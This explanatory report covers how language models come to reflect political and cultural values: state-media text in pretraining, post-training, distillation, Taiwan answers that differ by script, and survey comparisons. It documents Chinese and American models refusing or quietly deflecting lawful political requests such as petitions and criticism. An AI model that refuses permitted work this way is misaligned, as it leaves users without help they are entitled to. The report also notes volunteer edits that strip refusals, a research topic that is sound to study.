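Anyone who downloads a model also gets the effects of post-training, because post-training changes the weights too. Bhatia and colleagues trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on two popular sets of example conversations: WildChat, which contains real people's exchanges with ChatGPT, and Alpaca, which contains synthetic tasks. After training on WildChat, a small Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of the training. After training on Alpaca, that probability hardly changed, but support for immigration rose by 15 points. The next stage of post-training, in which the model learns which of two answers people prefer, usually had a smaller effect because both answers in the common datasets tend to take the same stance. However, one method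 raised support on climate change by 27 points.

Ceron and colleagues find the slant already present before post-training, while Bhatia and colleagues conclude that post-training largely sets a model's values. Both can be right, because Bhatia and colleagues deliberately left pretraining out of their study, and much of what they observed was a change in how often a model takes a side at all. A model could learn which side to favour from web text in pretraining, then learn when not to express that preference from example conversations in post-training.

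Developers' own servers also run software that may add hidden instructions to each conversation or block certain requests before they reach the model. A filter of this kind is not an embedded value and is not included in the downloaded weights. In an earlier study, Ko's *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3 Max returned error messages to some questions, including "Is Taiwan a country?" and "When is Taiwan's National Day?" Ko inferred from the errors that a server had blocked the questions. Anyone running a downloaded model would not encounter such a block, though the model itself might still avoid the same questions. Ko cites research showing that DeepSeek R1's censorship carries over to models distilled from it, which a filter on DeepSeek's website could not explain.

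Finally, adopters add values of their own. China Media Project's *Guided Intelligence* refers to documented cases in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates in which local adaptation of Chinese models censored human rights content or promoted narrower definitions of rights. A user in one of these countries might reasonably blame China for restrictions that a local adopter had added. Anyone who copies an adopter's derivative model also gets whatever the adopter trained into the weights, but not its written instructions, which are text that the adopter's software adds to each conversation.

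### How Chinese state media reached American models

Since pretraining text affects the weights, anyone who publishes enough text online can influence models they have no authority over. The best evidence that governments already do this is *State media control influences large language models*, which Waight, Yang and colleagues published in Nature in July 2026.

They began by looking for Chinese state writing in CulturaX, a public training dataset built from web pages. They compared nearly 190 million Chinese-language web documents with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the Communist Party's Publicity Department and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. The comparison counted shared sequences of five words and gave a similarity score from 0 for no shared sequences to 1 for identical ones. A score of 0.2 or higher counted as a match.

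About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of this text. When Waight and colleagues searched for copies of Chinese Wikipedia articles in the same way, they found one for every 12 matches. They also report a ratio of 41 to 1, but it overstates the difference because it counts copies of state text on any site and Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia.

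OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the companies' models had memorised text from Chinese state media. They gave each model the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web.

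Waight and colleagues next ran an experiment with Llama 2, an American open-weight model trained on very little Chinese text. They continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news that the state had scripted, other state-controlled news on similar subjects, or ordinary web pages. They gave every version the same English post-training and asked it about Chinese politics in Chinese. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. If the training had no effect, about 50% of answers would be judged more favourable. After only 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% were. At the end of the experiment, the version trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy and not an autocracy, while the version trained on ordinary web pages answered that it is an autocracy.

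All three sets made the answers more favourable, but the scripted news had the strongest effect. The experiment probably exaggerates what happens in practice, because Llama 2 was trained on the state articles last, and text used later in training tends to affect a model more. The experiment shows that state text can shift a model's answers, but it doesn't measure how much state text has shifted the answers of any commercial model.

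But commercial models do show the pattern the experiment predicts. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. On questions about China, they judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. On other questions the figure was 52.8%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Part of the gap may come from ordinary patriotic writing in Chinese rather than from state scripts, although censorship shapes that writing too.

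To see whether the pattern extends beyond China, Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. They gave two OpenAI and two Anthropic models 4,941 prompts about these countries, in English and in the local language. Where the press was less free, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government than those in English. This is a correlation, and other differences between the countries could contribute to it. The countries include Indonesia, Vietnam, Pakistan and Brazil, but South Africa is the only one in Africa. The method cannot cover languages that many countries share, such as Arabic, French and Spanish, so it leaves out much of the developing world. Waight and Yang write that the findings held when the team repeated its tests on newer models.

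A government can therefore influence models it does not regulate, even without trying to. Regulation may still matter more. When Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek R1 with GPT-4o, DeepSeek's answer was more favourable to China on 99% of the prompts.

### The same sentence in two scripts

The results of Ko's main experiment, from October 2026, are harder to attribute to the developer. People write Chinese in Traditional characters in Taiwan and in Simplified characters in mainland China, and a program can convert a sentence from one script to the other without changing its words. When Ko asked the original Bolt whether the sentence "Taiwan is part of the PRC" was true, the probability of "yes" was 0.91 in Simplified characters, 0.06 in Traditional characters and 0.03 in English.

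Ko tested Bolt and a recent Qwen model, each alongside a copy that volunteers had edited to stop refusing requests. People often choose such "uncensored" copies in the hope of escaping political censorship. He used 16 pairs of statements about sovereignty, each with one statement that fits the position of Taiwan's government, officially the Republic of China, and one that fits Beijing's. The score is the average difference:

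S = average of [P(yes to Taiwan's side) − P(yes to Beijing's side)]

A score of 1 means that the model always takes Taiwan's side, and −1 that it always takes Beijing's.

| Model | Traditional | Simplified | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt, original | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Bolt, edited | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| Qwen, original | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, edited | 0.20 | −0.15 | 0.20 |

The original Qwen refused 23 of 27 requests about the events of 1989, and the edited copy refused none. The edited copy also moved somewhat towards Taiwan's side, but it still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the PRC, with a probability of 0.77 in Traditional Chinese, 0.80 in English and 0.98 in Simplified Chinese. A model can therefore lose its refusals and keep its position, even if training can instil both together. Bolt is a poor test of this because the original had refused only once in 243 answers,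 so the edit had little to remove.

The most likely explanation for the gap between scripts is that the script indicates where a text comes from. Ko sampled 740,000 Chinese web documents and found that, among those mentioning Taiwan, documents in Simplified characters used Beijing's political vocabulary 3.7 times as often as those in Traditional characters. A model trained on such text would learn to write in each script the way people who use it usually do. This explanation remains a plausible guess, because the sample came from a public dataset that neither model is known to have been trained on.

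Ko states that the Taiwanese side of each pair is his own position, and an official in Beijing would reverse the scale. The gap between the scripts does not depend on who is right, however, because the same sentence gets opposite answers in the two scripts. Wording is a more serious problem. When Ko replaced "Taiwan" with "the Republic of China (Taiwan)", Bolt's probability of "yes" in Simplified characters fell from 0.91 to 0.23. The gap in the overall score hardly narrowed, but the 0.91 applies to only one sentence. Ko also used heavily compressed versions of both models, which may have affected the results.

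His earlier study, from February, is weaker. Ko asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan and reports that 15 models answered differently in Chinese and English. His results support only 12, since Llama 3.3, Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 got identical marks in both languages. Several American models did worse in Chinese. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, for example, each passed all ten questions in English but only eight in Chinese. With so few questions, differences of that size could be chance. Ko has since found that the keyword rules behind such marks often fail an answer merely for reporting Beijing's claim, or even for denying it.

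The October study also shows how easily an adopter can override a default. Ko gave the edited Qwen four sentences of instructions, including a statement that the Republic of China (Taiwan) is a sovereign state, and its scores rose to between 0.93 and 0.97 in all three columns of the table. Because the instructions contained the answers to the test, this result shows that the model follows instructions. Ko expects that opposite instructions would work just as well.

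### The nationality of a model

Suppose an American company trains a model, a Chinese company distils it into a second model, and another American company distils the second into a third. What nationality is the third model?

The answers in WildChat come from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and when Bhatia and colleagues trained a Chinese Qwen model on them, it also became more neutral about immigration. Nvidia lists data made with three Chinese models, Qwen, Kimi and GLM, among the material for Bolt's post-training. Nobody outside Nvidia can tell whether that data influenced Bolt's answers about Taiwan, which might equally come from web text.

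The last model is legally American because an American company released it and answers to American courts, but its values depend on the questions the Chinese model was asked to generate the training data. If they were all about mathematics, the last model might learn little of the Chinese model's position on Taiwan, but it could learn a good deal from answers to thousands of questions about history. Each of the three companies also used its own pretraining text, any of which may have included articles scripted by the Publicity Department.

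A model's country of origin is still a useful first clue to its values, as the comparison between DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o shows. But a buyer who chose Bolt because it was American and tested it only in English would have had no warning of what it writes in Simplified Chinese.

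## Whose moral and cultural views models express

A model's country of origin doesn't reliably predict how it will answer questions about divorce, God or smacking a child, even if it predicts answers about Taiwan. Chinese and American models give much the same answers to such moral and cultural questions, and those answers are closer to American opinion than to Chinese or Egyptian opinion. Nearly all the evidence comes from surveys that social scientists wrote for people, so its value depends on what a model's survey answers can show.

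### Giving a model a survey

The World Values Survey has asked people around the world standard questions since 1981. Its seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, covers more than 60 countries and includes questions about religion, politics, work and family. In one group of 19 questions, people rate how far actions such as divorce, euthanasia and casual sex can be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 36 statements, such as "I think children should be taught to be loyal to their country". People rate how well each one describes them, from 1 to 5. The statements cover six concerns: care, equality, proportionality (people getting what they have earned), loyalty, authority and purity.

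Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, put both surveys to models and compared the answers with people's. Raw ratings would mislead, because some respondents give high marks to everything. Haslett and colleagues therefore subtracted each respondent's own average first, so that only the pattern of higher and lower marks remained. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the model's list of numbers, a, and a person's list, b:

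cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

The result is 1 if the patterns are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The example below uses three questions and invented numbers.

| | Divorce | Smacking a child | Dodging a bus fare | Average | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 9 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3, −3, 0 |
| Person A | 7 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3, −3, 0 |
| Person B | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 0, 1, −1 |

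Person A rates everything lower than the model does but in the same pattern, so their similarity is 1. For Person B, the top of the fraction is (3 × 0) + (−3 × 1) + (0 × −1) = −3 and the bottom is √18 × √2 = 6, so the similarity is −0.5. The raw ratings would have given similarities of 0.99 for Person A and 0.87 for Person B, making Person B look like a close match. Haslett and colleagues also divided each list by its standard deviation, which does not change the cosine.

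### Twenty models and two populations

Haslett and colleagues gave the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the World Values Survey to ten models from American companies, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, and ten from Chinese companies, including versions of Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and Ernie. Each model answered each survey 20 times in English and 20 times in Chinese, then did so again after being told it was Chinese, and again after being told it was American. The human answers came from 517 Chinese and 515 American people for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, and from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American people for the World Values Survey.

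All the models answered more like American respondents than Chinese ones. On the World Values Survey, their average similarity to Chinese respondents was 0.30 lower than their similarity to American ones. This gap was about 0.285 for Chinese models and 0.315 for American ones, a difference of only 0.03. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the gap was about 0.18, with no detectable difference between Chinese and American models.

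A few subjects account for much of the gap. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the models and the Americans gave their highest ratings to statements about care, while the Chinese respondents rated these only about average. Leaving those statements out reduced the gap by about a third. On the World Values Survey, the models and the Americans rated homosexuality, casual sex, abortion and divorce as more justifiable than the Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment and wrongly claiming government benefits as less justifiable. If anything, Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did.

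Prompting in Chinese helped only slightly. On the World Values Survey, matching the language to the respondents raised similarity by 0.042, and matching the persona (the nationality the model was told to adopt) raised it by 0.038. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, both effects were below 0.02. The gap of 0.30 is already between Chinese respondents and answers the models gave in Chinese.

The result is a little weaker than "all twenty models" suggests. Five models, including Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o and Ernie 4.5, refused at least one World Values Survey question on all 20 attempts, so the main comparison on that survey covers eight Chinese models and seven American ones. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people, so some of the apparent American tilt probably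 comes from the questionnaire or the way similarity was measured. Haslett and colleagues checked for this and found that every model tilted towards the Americans substantially more than the Chinese average did.

The researchers can only guess at the causes. About half of the text on the web is in English. Some Chinese developers may have distilled American models, as OpenAI alleges DeepSeek did. Developers in both countries also train models to be harmless, which is close to what the questionnaire means by care.

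Newer models have superseded all twenty, so the results for closed models are mostly of historical interest. The results for open-weight models can still matter, because new releases don't change weights already downloaded and adopters keep using them. For example, the Ugandan model Sunflower is built on Qwen 3, and a large Qwen 3 model is among the twenty.

### Whether origin matters after all

Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026), that models reflect the values of the country that made them. They collected 281 statements from Kialo, a debating website, and asked two American models (GPT-4.1 and Llama 3) and two Chinese ones (DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 2.5) whether they agreed. The American models answered in English and the Chinese models in Chinese. Each statement counted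 towards one or more of psychologist Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, such as acceptance of unequal power. For example, the American models generally agreed that unpaid internships should be banned and the Chinese models disagreed, which the researchers interpreted as greater Chinese acceptance of hierarchy. On all six dimensions, the two groups of models differed in the same direction as the two populations.

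This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the comparison uses only the statements on which the two groups of models disagreed, so it was bound to find differences and could only show their direction. The four tested models also produced the scores that link each statement to a dimension, although four people checked a sample of the scores. The Chinese result depends heavily on Qwen. When Negru and colleagues used all the statements and looked at each model separately, Qwen matched Chinese values on every dimension, but DeepSeek looked American on hierarchy and scored highest of the four on indulgence.

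The two studies also differ in that Haslett and colleagues asked which population a model is nearer to, while Negru and colleagues asked how Chinese models differ from American ones. A Chinese model could be nearer to American views on most subjects and still be a little closer to Chinese views than Llama is, as the small origin effect in the World Values Survey results would suggest.

Where a model's origin does affect its moral views, the effect seems to depend on the subject and the language. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared DeepSeek with four Western models on moral dilemmas. In Mandarin, DeepSeek rated questionable behaviour towards institutions as less acceptable than the Western models did (2.36 against 2.84 on average), and questionable behaviour between individuals as more acceptable (2.12 against 1.79). In English, the difference over institutions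 was about half as large. The difference over individuals largely disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with other dilemmas and model versions, so only the result for institutions looks dependable.

More recent models don't divide neatly by country either. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) put questions from the European Social Survey to ten models and scored, from 0 to 1, how closely each model's answers matched those of some 50,000 respondents. On the questions every model answered, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.745, DeepSeek V4 0.608 and GPT-5.5 0.581. The two American models' scores were much further apart than those of GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4.

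In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) asked a Polish, an American and a small Chinese model how important God is in the lives of people described by country, age, sex and education. The Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, did worst on Chinese people, the reverse of what might be expected. Of the Chinese people, 52% had given the lowest possible answer. They used only that question, so their result shows that a Chinese model can badly misjudge Chinese people, but not that it usually does.

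### Comparisons with people in adopting countries

Haslett and colleagues had no respondents from adopting countries, and a model that is closer to Americans than to Chinese people might be close to Kenyans or far from them. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) compared models with respondents in 66 countries on 144 questions from the World Values Survey. They asked each model to give a percentage for every possible answer and compared these with respondents' actual percentages. They measured the difference with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest amount of movement that would turn one set of percentages into the other, so moving 10% of respondents from "agree" to "strongly agree" counts for less than moving them to "strongly disagree". They then turned the distance into a score on which 1 is a perfect match.

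DeepSeek R1 came closest to the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895), and was furthest from Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788). When asked in English, it scored 0.817 for China. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern. Slovakia and Mongolia also scored high, so the ranking does not simply put rich Western countries first.

A country whose people hold middling opinions will resemble almost any moderate set of answers, so some of these scores reflect the country more than the model. Liu and colleagues therefore also scored each country against the average of human opinion worldwide. DeepSeek R1 matched the United States about as well as that average did. It matched some other developed countries better than the average did, and Myanmar, Egypt and Libya worse. Newer models have superseded all the models in this study too, including GPT-5.

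Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested four later models, whose developers have since released newer ones. They used 101 questions from the World Values Survey and compared the models' answers with those of respondents in thirteen countries: Egypt, Jordan, Morocco, Kenya, India, Mexico, Colombia, Argentina, China, Russia, Britain, Canada and the United States. They put each question in the respondents' language and framed it in four ways. The first version did not mention a country. In the second, the user said which country they were from. In the third, the researchers told the model to answer as if it came from that country, and in the fourth, they asked it to predict how someone from there would answer.

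The table gives the average improvement over the model's plain answer in English, with the distance between a model and a population measured from 0 to 1. A negative number means the answers moved away from the population's.

| Model | Local language only | User's country | Persona | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
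| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

The first column is closest to ordinary use, where someone in Cairo or Delhi just types a question. Using the local language barely helped, and it made Qwen, the only Chinese and only open-weight model of the four, noticeably worse. The Kenyans in this comparison took the survey in English, so their language would not indicate to a model where they were from.

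Asking for a prediction worked better than assigning a persona for every model except Claude. Even the best results closed only about a fifth of the original distance of 0.31 to 0.37. Most of the improvement came on subjects where national differences are well known, above all religion. The models did much worse on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 predicted far more trust than Indians reported, and missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents reported. The models evidently encode the fact that Egyptians are more religious than the British, but their answers reflect little of this unless the prompt asks for it. An adopter could ask for predictions in the prompt, though on less familiar subjects the result may only be a stereotype.

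Liu and colleagues got better results from switching to the local language, which improved the match in over 82% of 240 cases and raised DeepSeek R1's score for China from 0.817 to 0.850. Their method may explain the difference. They asked models to give percentages for every answer, while Haslett and colleagues and Wedgwood and colleagues asked for a single answer. Giving percentages is much like forecasting a poll, and the language gives the model a clue about who is being polled. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation. None of the eight languages in Liu and colleagues' test originated in Africa or South Asia.

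A similar default appears in Arabic-speaking settings. In *Calibrated to Whom?*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) studied JEV, a model that assigns probabilities to fixed options instead of writing text. Without a persona, its answers were closer to those it gave with an American persona than to those it gave with a Saudi one, though they differed from both. The study compared these default answers only with the model's own portrayals of the two nationalities, and its portrayal of a Saudi may be wrong.

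*Pancasila-Dilemmas* (Supryadi, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,834 dilemmas drawn from Indonesian news stories, each with four possible responses. It sorts them by the five principles of Pancasila, Indonesia's state ideology: religion, humanity, unity, democracy and social justice. Five people from a group of 185 Indonesians answered each question, and the study scored 50 models by the share of those five who chose the same response as the model. With a neutral prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 0.515, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max 0.513 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 0.508. Models adapted to Southeast Asia did about as well as the models they were built on, or slightly better.

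Supryadi and colleagues conclude that models capture Indonesian values poorly, especially on religion and unity. But the Indonesian respondents often disagreed with each other. Always choosing the most popular answer would have scored only 0.616, and the published agreement statistics imply that two respondents chose the same answer roughly 40% of the time. By that estimate, the better models agreed with a given respondent somewhat more often than another respondent did. The evidence for a near tie between Chinese and American models is stronger than the evidence that models capture Indonesian values poorly.

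### From survey answers to conduct

An adopter wants to know what a model will tell a user who asks, for example, whether to put her mother in a care home. A survey score is only indirect evidence of that.

The first difficulty is that the format of a question can affect the answer. When Supryadi and colleagues removed the four options and let the models write freely, many proposed a cooperative solution more than 75% of the time, whereas people's choices had been spread much more evenly among cooperating, compromising, insisting and avoiding the conflict. A user who describes such a dilemma to a chatbot also gets a free-form answer. Some models also often give different answers to the same question. When Wightman and colleagues asked every question 20 times, DeepSeek V4 gave the same answer each time on only 15% of them, compared with 77% for Claude Opus 4.6.

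Survey answers don't predict people's choices very well either. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, gave more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore a standard values questionnaire, then asked them to rank the values that mattered in particular situations. The questionnaire predicted which of two values a person would rank higher about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Priorities also depended on the subject. People put conformity above making their own choices on law and social justice, but did the reverse by a wide margin on personal life decisions. The true link between questionnaire answers and priorities may be stronger, because a language model matched the values people named to the questionnaire's categories, and any mistakes would have pushed the result towards 50%.

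*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It turned World Values Survey questions into practical choices, such as a decision about religion in a workplace policy. Models' direct answers to the survey predicted their choices for most of the values covered. Predicting a choice about the same value is easier than predicting which of two values a model will favor, which may be why the two results differ. A large gap in survey answers is therefore a good reason to expect differences in behavior, but it gives little idea of how large they will be or in which conversations they will appear.

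National averages also obscure differences within countries. Yao and colleagues found that groups within a country, divided by age, sex, region or ethnicity, differed almost as much as the countries did (0.306 against 0.354 on their measure). Wightman and colleagues found that respondents' country explained about as much of how closely a model matched them as fifteen personal characteristics combined, including education, income and religion. Models tended to match richer and better educated people more closely. If that holds outside Europe, a model may suit a lawyer in Nairobi much better than a farmer a few hours away, and a single score for Kenya would not show the difference.

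Researchers who want a national standard of values have to decide how much disagreement to ignore. For *LKValues*, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 205 Sri Lankans online and kept the 40 values that more than half of them endorsed as the basis for training and testing models. They chose a low threshold to keep values that vary between regions and religions, but this means a value with 51% support counts as Sri Lankan just as much as one that nearly everybody holds.

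Refusals also distort the comparisons. In Wightman and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 refused or gave no valid answer 21% of the time, compared with 1% for DeepSeek V4. The researchers dropped the eight questions that at least one model never answered, most of which were about controversial topics or particular institutions. In Wedgwood and colleagues' table, Gemini's score for prediction covers only 79% of the questions, largely because it often refused in Arabic. The comparisons therefore leave out questions that some models didn't answer, and models may well differ more on those than on the rest.

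Models' training data probably also includes material about the World Values Survey and its published results, which is one reason Wightman and colleagues used a different survey. A model that has memorized Americans' answers may repeat them without showing the same tendency in its other responses. Political scientists have also questioned whether the survey's value scales mean the same thing outside rich democracies, which would affect any comparison with Egypt or Myanmar.

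The surveys are weakest on politics. Haslett and colleagues used only the 19 questions about justifiable actions, partly because the World Values Survey has no Chinese answers to some of its questions about security and political regimes, so their finding covers divorce and the death penalty but not one-party rule. DeepSeek R1 shows why this gap matters. Its opinions were closest to those of Americans in Liu and colleagues' comparison, but in Waight and colleagues' test it almost always gave answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o's.

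## What models refuse or reframe, and whose rules they follow

DeepSeek R1's answers are close to American opinion on divorce and to Beijing's position on China. This is roughly what one would expect if the model learned from the same web as other models and its developer then had to satisfy a Chinese regulator. American developers face no such regulator, but their models also refuse political requests, and sometimes cite Thai criminal law as the reason.

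A model can refuse a request, or it can comply but select facts and wording that favour one position. Such framing is harder to spot than a refusal. Researchers first measured refusals, which are easier to count, but framing now seems to be more common.

### The rules on each side

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe how the state enforces these rules. Companies must pass a security assessment, register their algorithms, use lawful training data, and screen and retrain their models to prevent banned content. The Cyberspace Administration of China,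 the internet regulator, audits companies and can fine them or shut them down. It counted 238 services that completed the filing process in 2024.

The regulator's demands can change a model at several stages. After a 2025 campaign, it reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable sources of training data and that another company, 360, had improved its blocking of politically sensitive content. Of these changes, only the one to training data would necessarily affect people who download the weights.

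In 2024 a technical document known as the Basic Requirements turned the general principles into tests. A model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions on prohibited subjects. It must also refuse no more than 5% of a second set, on subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups. A developer therefore can't pass by making its model refuse every political question, because the model has to give acceptable answers on many subjects. A national standard replaced the document in November 2025.

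These rules apply to services that companies offer to the public in China. Pan and Xu write that the government must approve every Chinese model before release, but the article they cite covers only services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". A file that a Kenyan developer downloads from Hugging Face is not a service in China. The restrictions probably reach Kenya because a company that has trained a model to meet the rules at home would have to pay for a second version to export. This seems to give companies a reason to follow Chinese rules abroad when they release model weights, whereas Erie and Streinz found no such reason for them to follow Chinese data law abroad.

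No American law sets political content requirements of this kind, so the companies write their own rules, which differ. Anthropic says it trains Claude to be politically even-handed. xAI, which makes Grok, says it wants to maximise users' control. The effects are visible in a 2026 study by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* found that Claude models often declined to give a yes-or-no opinion of a government, while Grok almost never declined.

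American companies also set rules for users. Meta's licence for Llama 4 comes with a policy that forbids, among other things, breaking the law, military use and unlicensed medical or legal practice. Alibaba released Qwen 3, and DeepSeek released R1, under standard software licences that don't list banned uses. Llama 4's terms are therefore more restrictive, but they don't change the model's answers, and Meta has no practical way to monitor what people do with copies on their own machines.

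The American government has also started to take an interest in what models write. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for leading open models "founded on American values" and for federal agencies to buy only from developers whose models are free of "top-down ideological bias". A condition on purchases is much weaker than the power to shut a company down, but it is still political pressure on developers.

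### Refusals in Chinese models

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in most cases 100 times each. They took the questions from events censored on social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. In Chinese, Baichuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

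Some Chinese models also gave more completely wrong answers than the American models. DeepSeek was completely wrong about 22% of the time, compared with 6 to 10% for the GPT models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. An error like that may come from censorship or from the usual tendency of models to make things up. Baichuan and ChatGLM were completely wrong only about 8% of the time, no worse than the American models, so the evidence on accuracy is less consistent than the evidence on refusals.

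Pan and Xu also asked the questions in English, to check whether Chinese models refuse more simply because they learned from censored Chinese text. All the models refused less in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. That gap shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models were not just worse at answering. Of the Chinese models, ChatGLM refused least and was the only one tested in a version that predates the Interim Measures. But it also came from a university, which could explain its low refusal rate equally well. Pan and Xu acknowledge that none of this proves that regulation caused the refusals.

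The bigger problem is that seven of the nine models date from 2023, including every Chinese model except DeepSeek. The study is good evidence about the first generation of Chinese chatbots, but it supports few conclusions about the models people download today.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested more recent models. (They are a different team from the one that compared models with public opinion in 66 countries.) They began with a simple comparison of four Chinese and four American models. They matched 58 harmful political requests, on subjects such as rigging an election, with 58 harmful requests of similar severity that had nothing to do with politics. Their measure was

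D = (Chinese political − Chinese other) − (American political − American other)

where each term is a refusal rate. D came out at 18.4 percentage points, which looks like a special Chinese reluctance about politics. But there are 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four, and 17 of them give a difference at least this large (p = 0.243). Leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini reduced D to −0.9. The national comparison therefore shows very little, because it depends on which few models the researchers happened to pick.

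Liu and colleagues' main experiment avoids this problem by comparing each model with itself. They wrote 216 lawful, peaceful political requests in the voice of an ordinary citizen. Each request came in three versions, one set in Chinese cities, one in a foreign democracy and one in invented towns, which differed only in the names of the places and the government. Half the requests asked for help organising other people, for example in a petition, boycott or strike, and half asked for help with research or writing that the user would do alone. Half supported the government's policy and half opposed it. The table gives the percentage of English requests that the models refused.

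| Models | Set in China | Set abroad | Invented place | Organising | Working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 | 59.7 | 32.6 |
| Four American | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 15.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B | 36.8 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 48.6 | 5.6 |

The Chinese models' refusals rose by 62 points when the place in the request was China instead of a foreign country. In one case, Kimi provided a framework for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but declined to do so for Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels.

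The Chinese models' refusals rose by 27 points when a request involved organising people and by 15 when it involved opposing the government. The models refused more than half of the requests to organise people in support of the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors tolerated a good deal of criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. The models were less selective than the censors, though, since they also refused 42% of the requests to criticise the government without organising anyone. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify such requests instead of acting on them, three of the four recognised 95% of them as involving no mobilisation, so those three evidently refused criticism even though they could distinguish it from organising.

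American models show a weaker version of both patterns. They refused 23% of the requests set in China but almost none of those set in other countries. The two small open-weight models, one of them American, reacted even more strongly to organising than the Chinese group did, with a difference of 43 points. The Chinese models are therefore distinctive in how strongly they react to Chinese place names, but not in their reluctance to help people organise.

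The column for requests set abroad matters most to an adopter. Chinese models refused about a quarter of those requests, and the American models refused none. The foreign cities were in democracies such as France, Canada and Japan, so refusal rates for requests about Kampala or Jakarta could be higher or lower.

Refusal counts can also miss answers that avoid helping without openly refusing, for example by sending the user to official channels. These made up 23% of the Chinese models' political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. An auditor who looked only for phrases like "I can't help with that" would overstate how often the models cooperated in Chinese.

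Liu and colleagues could not separate refusals that come from a model's weights from blocks by the developer's service, and they counted both as refusals. Their figures may therefore overstate how often downloaded copies refuse.

### American models and other countries' speech laws

The Oversight Board's study comes closer to testing the models themselves, because the cloud services' extra content filters were switched off. In March 2026 its researchers sent English requests from Australia to ten models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. They asked for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about leaders and governments in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States, have no such laws or rarely use them. On average the models refused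 34% of the requests about the first group and 14% of those about the second.

The averages hide large differences between models.

| Model | Refused, permissive places (%) | Refused, restrictive places (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 30 |
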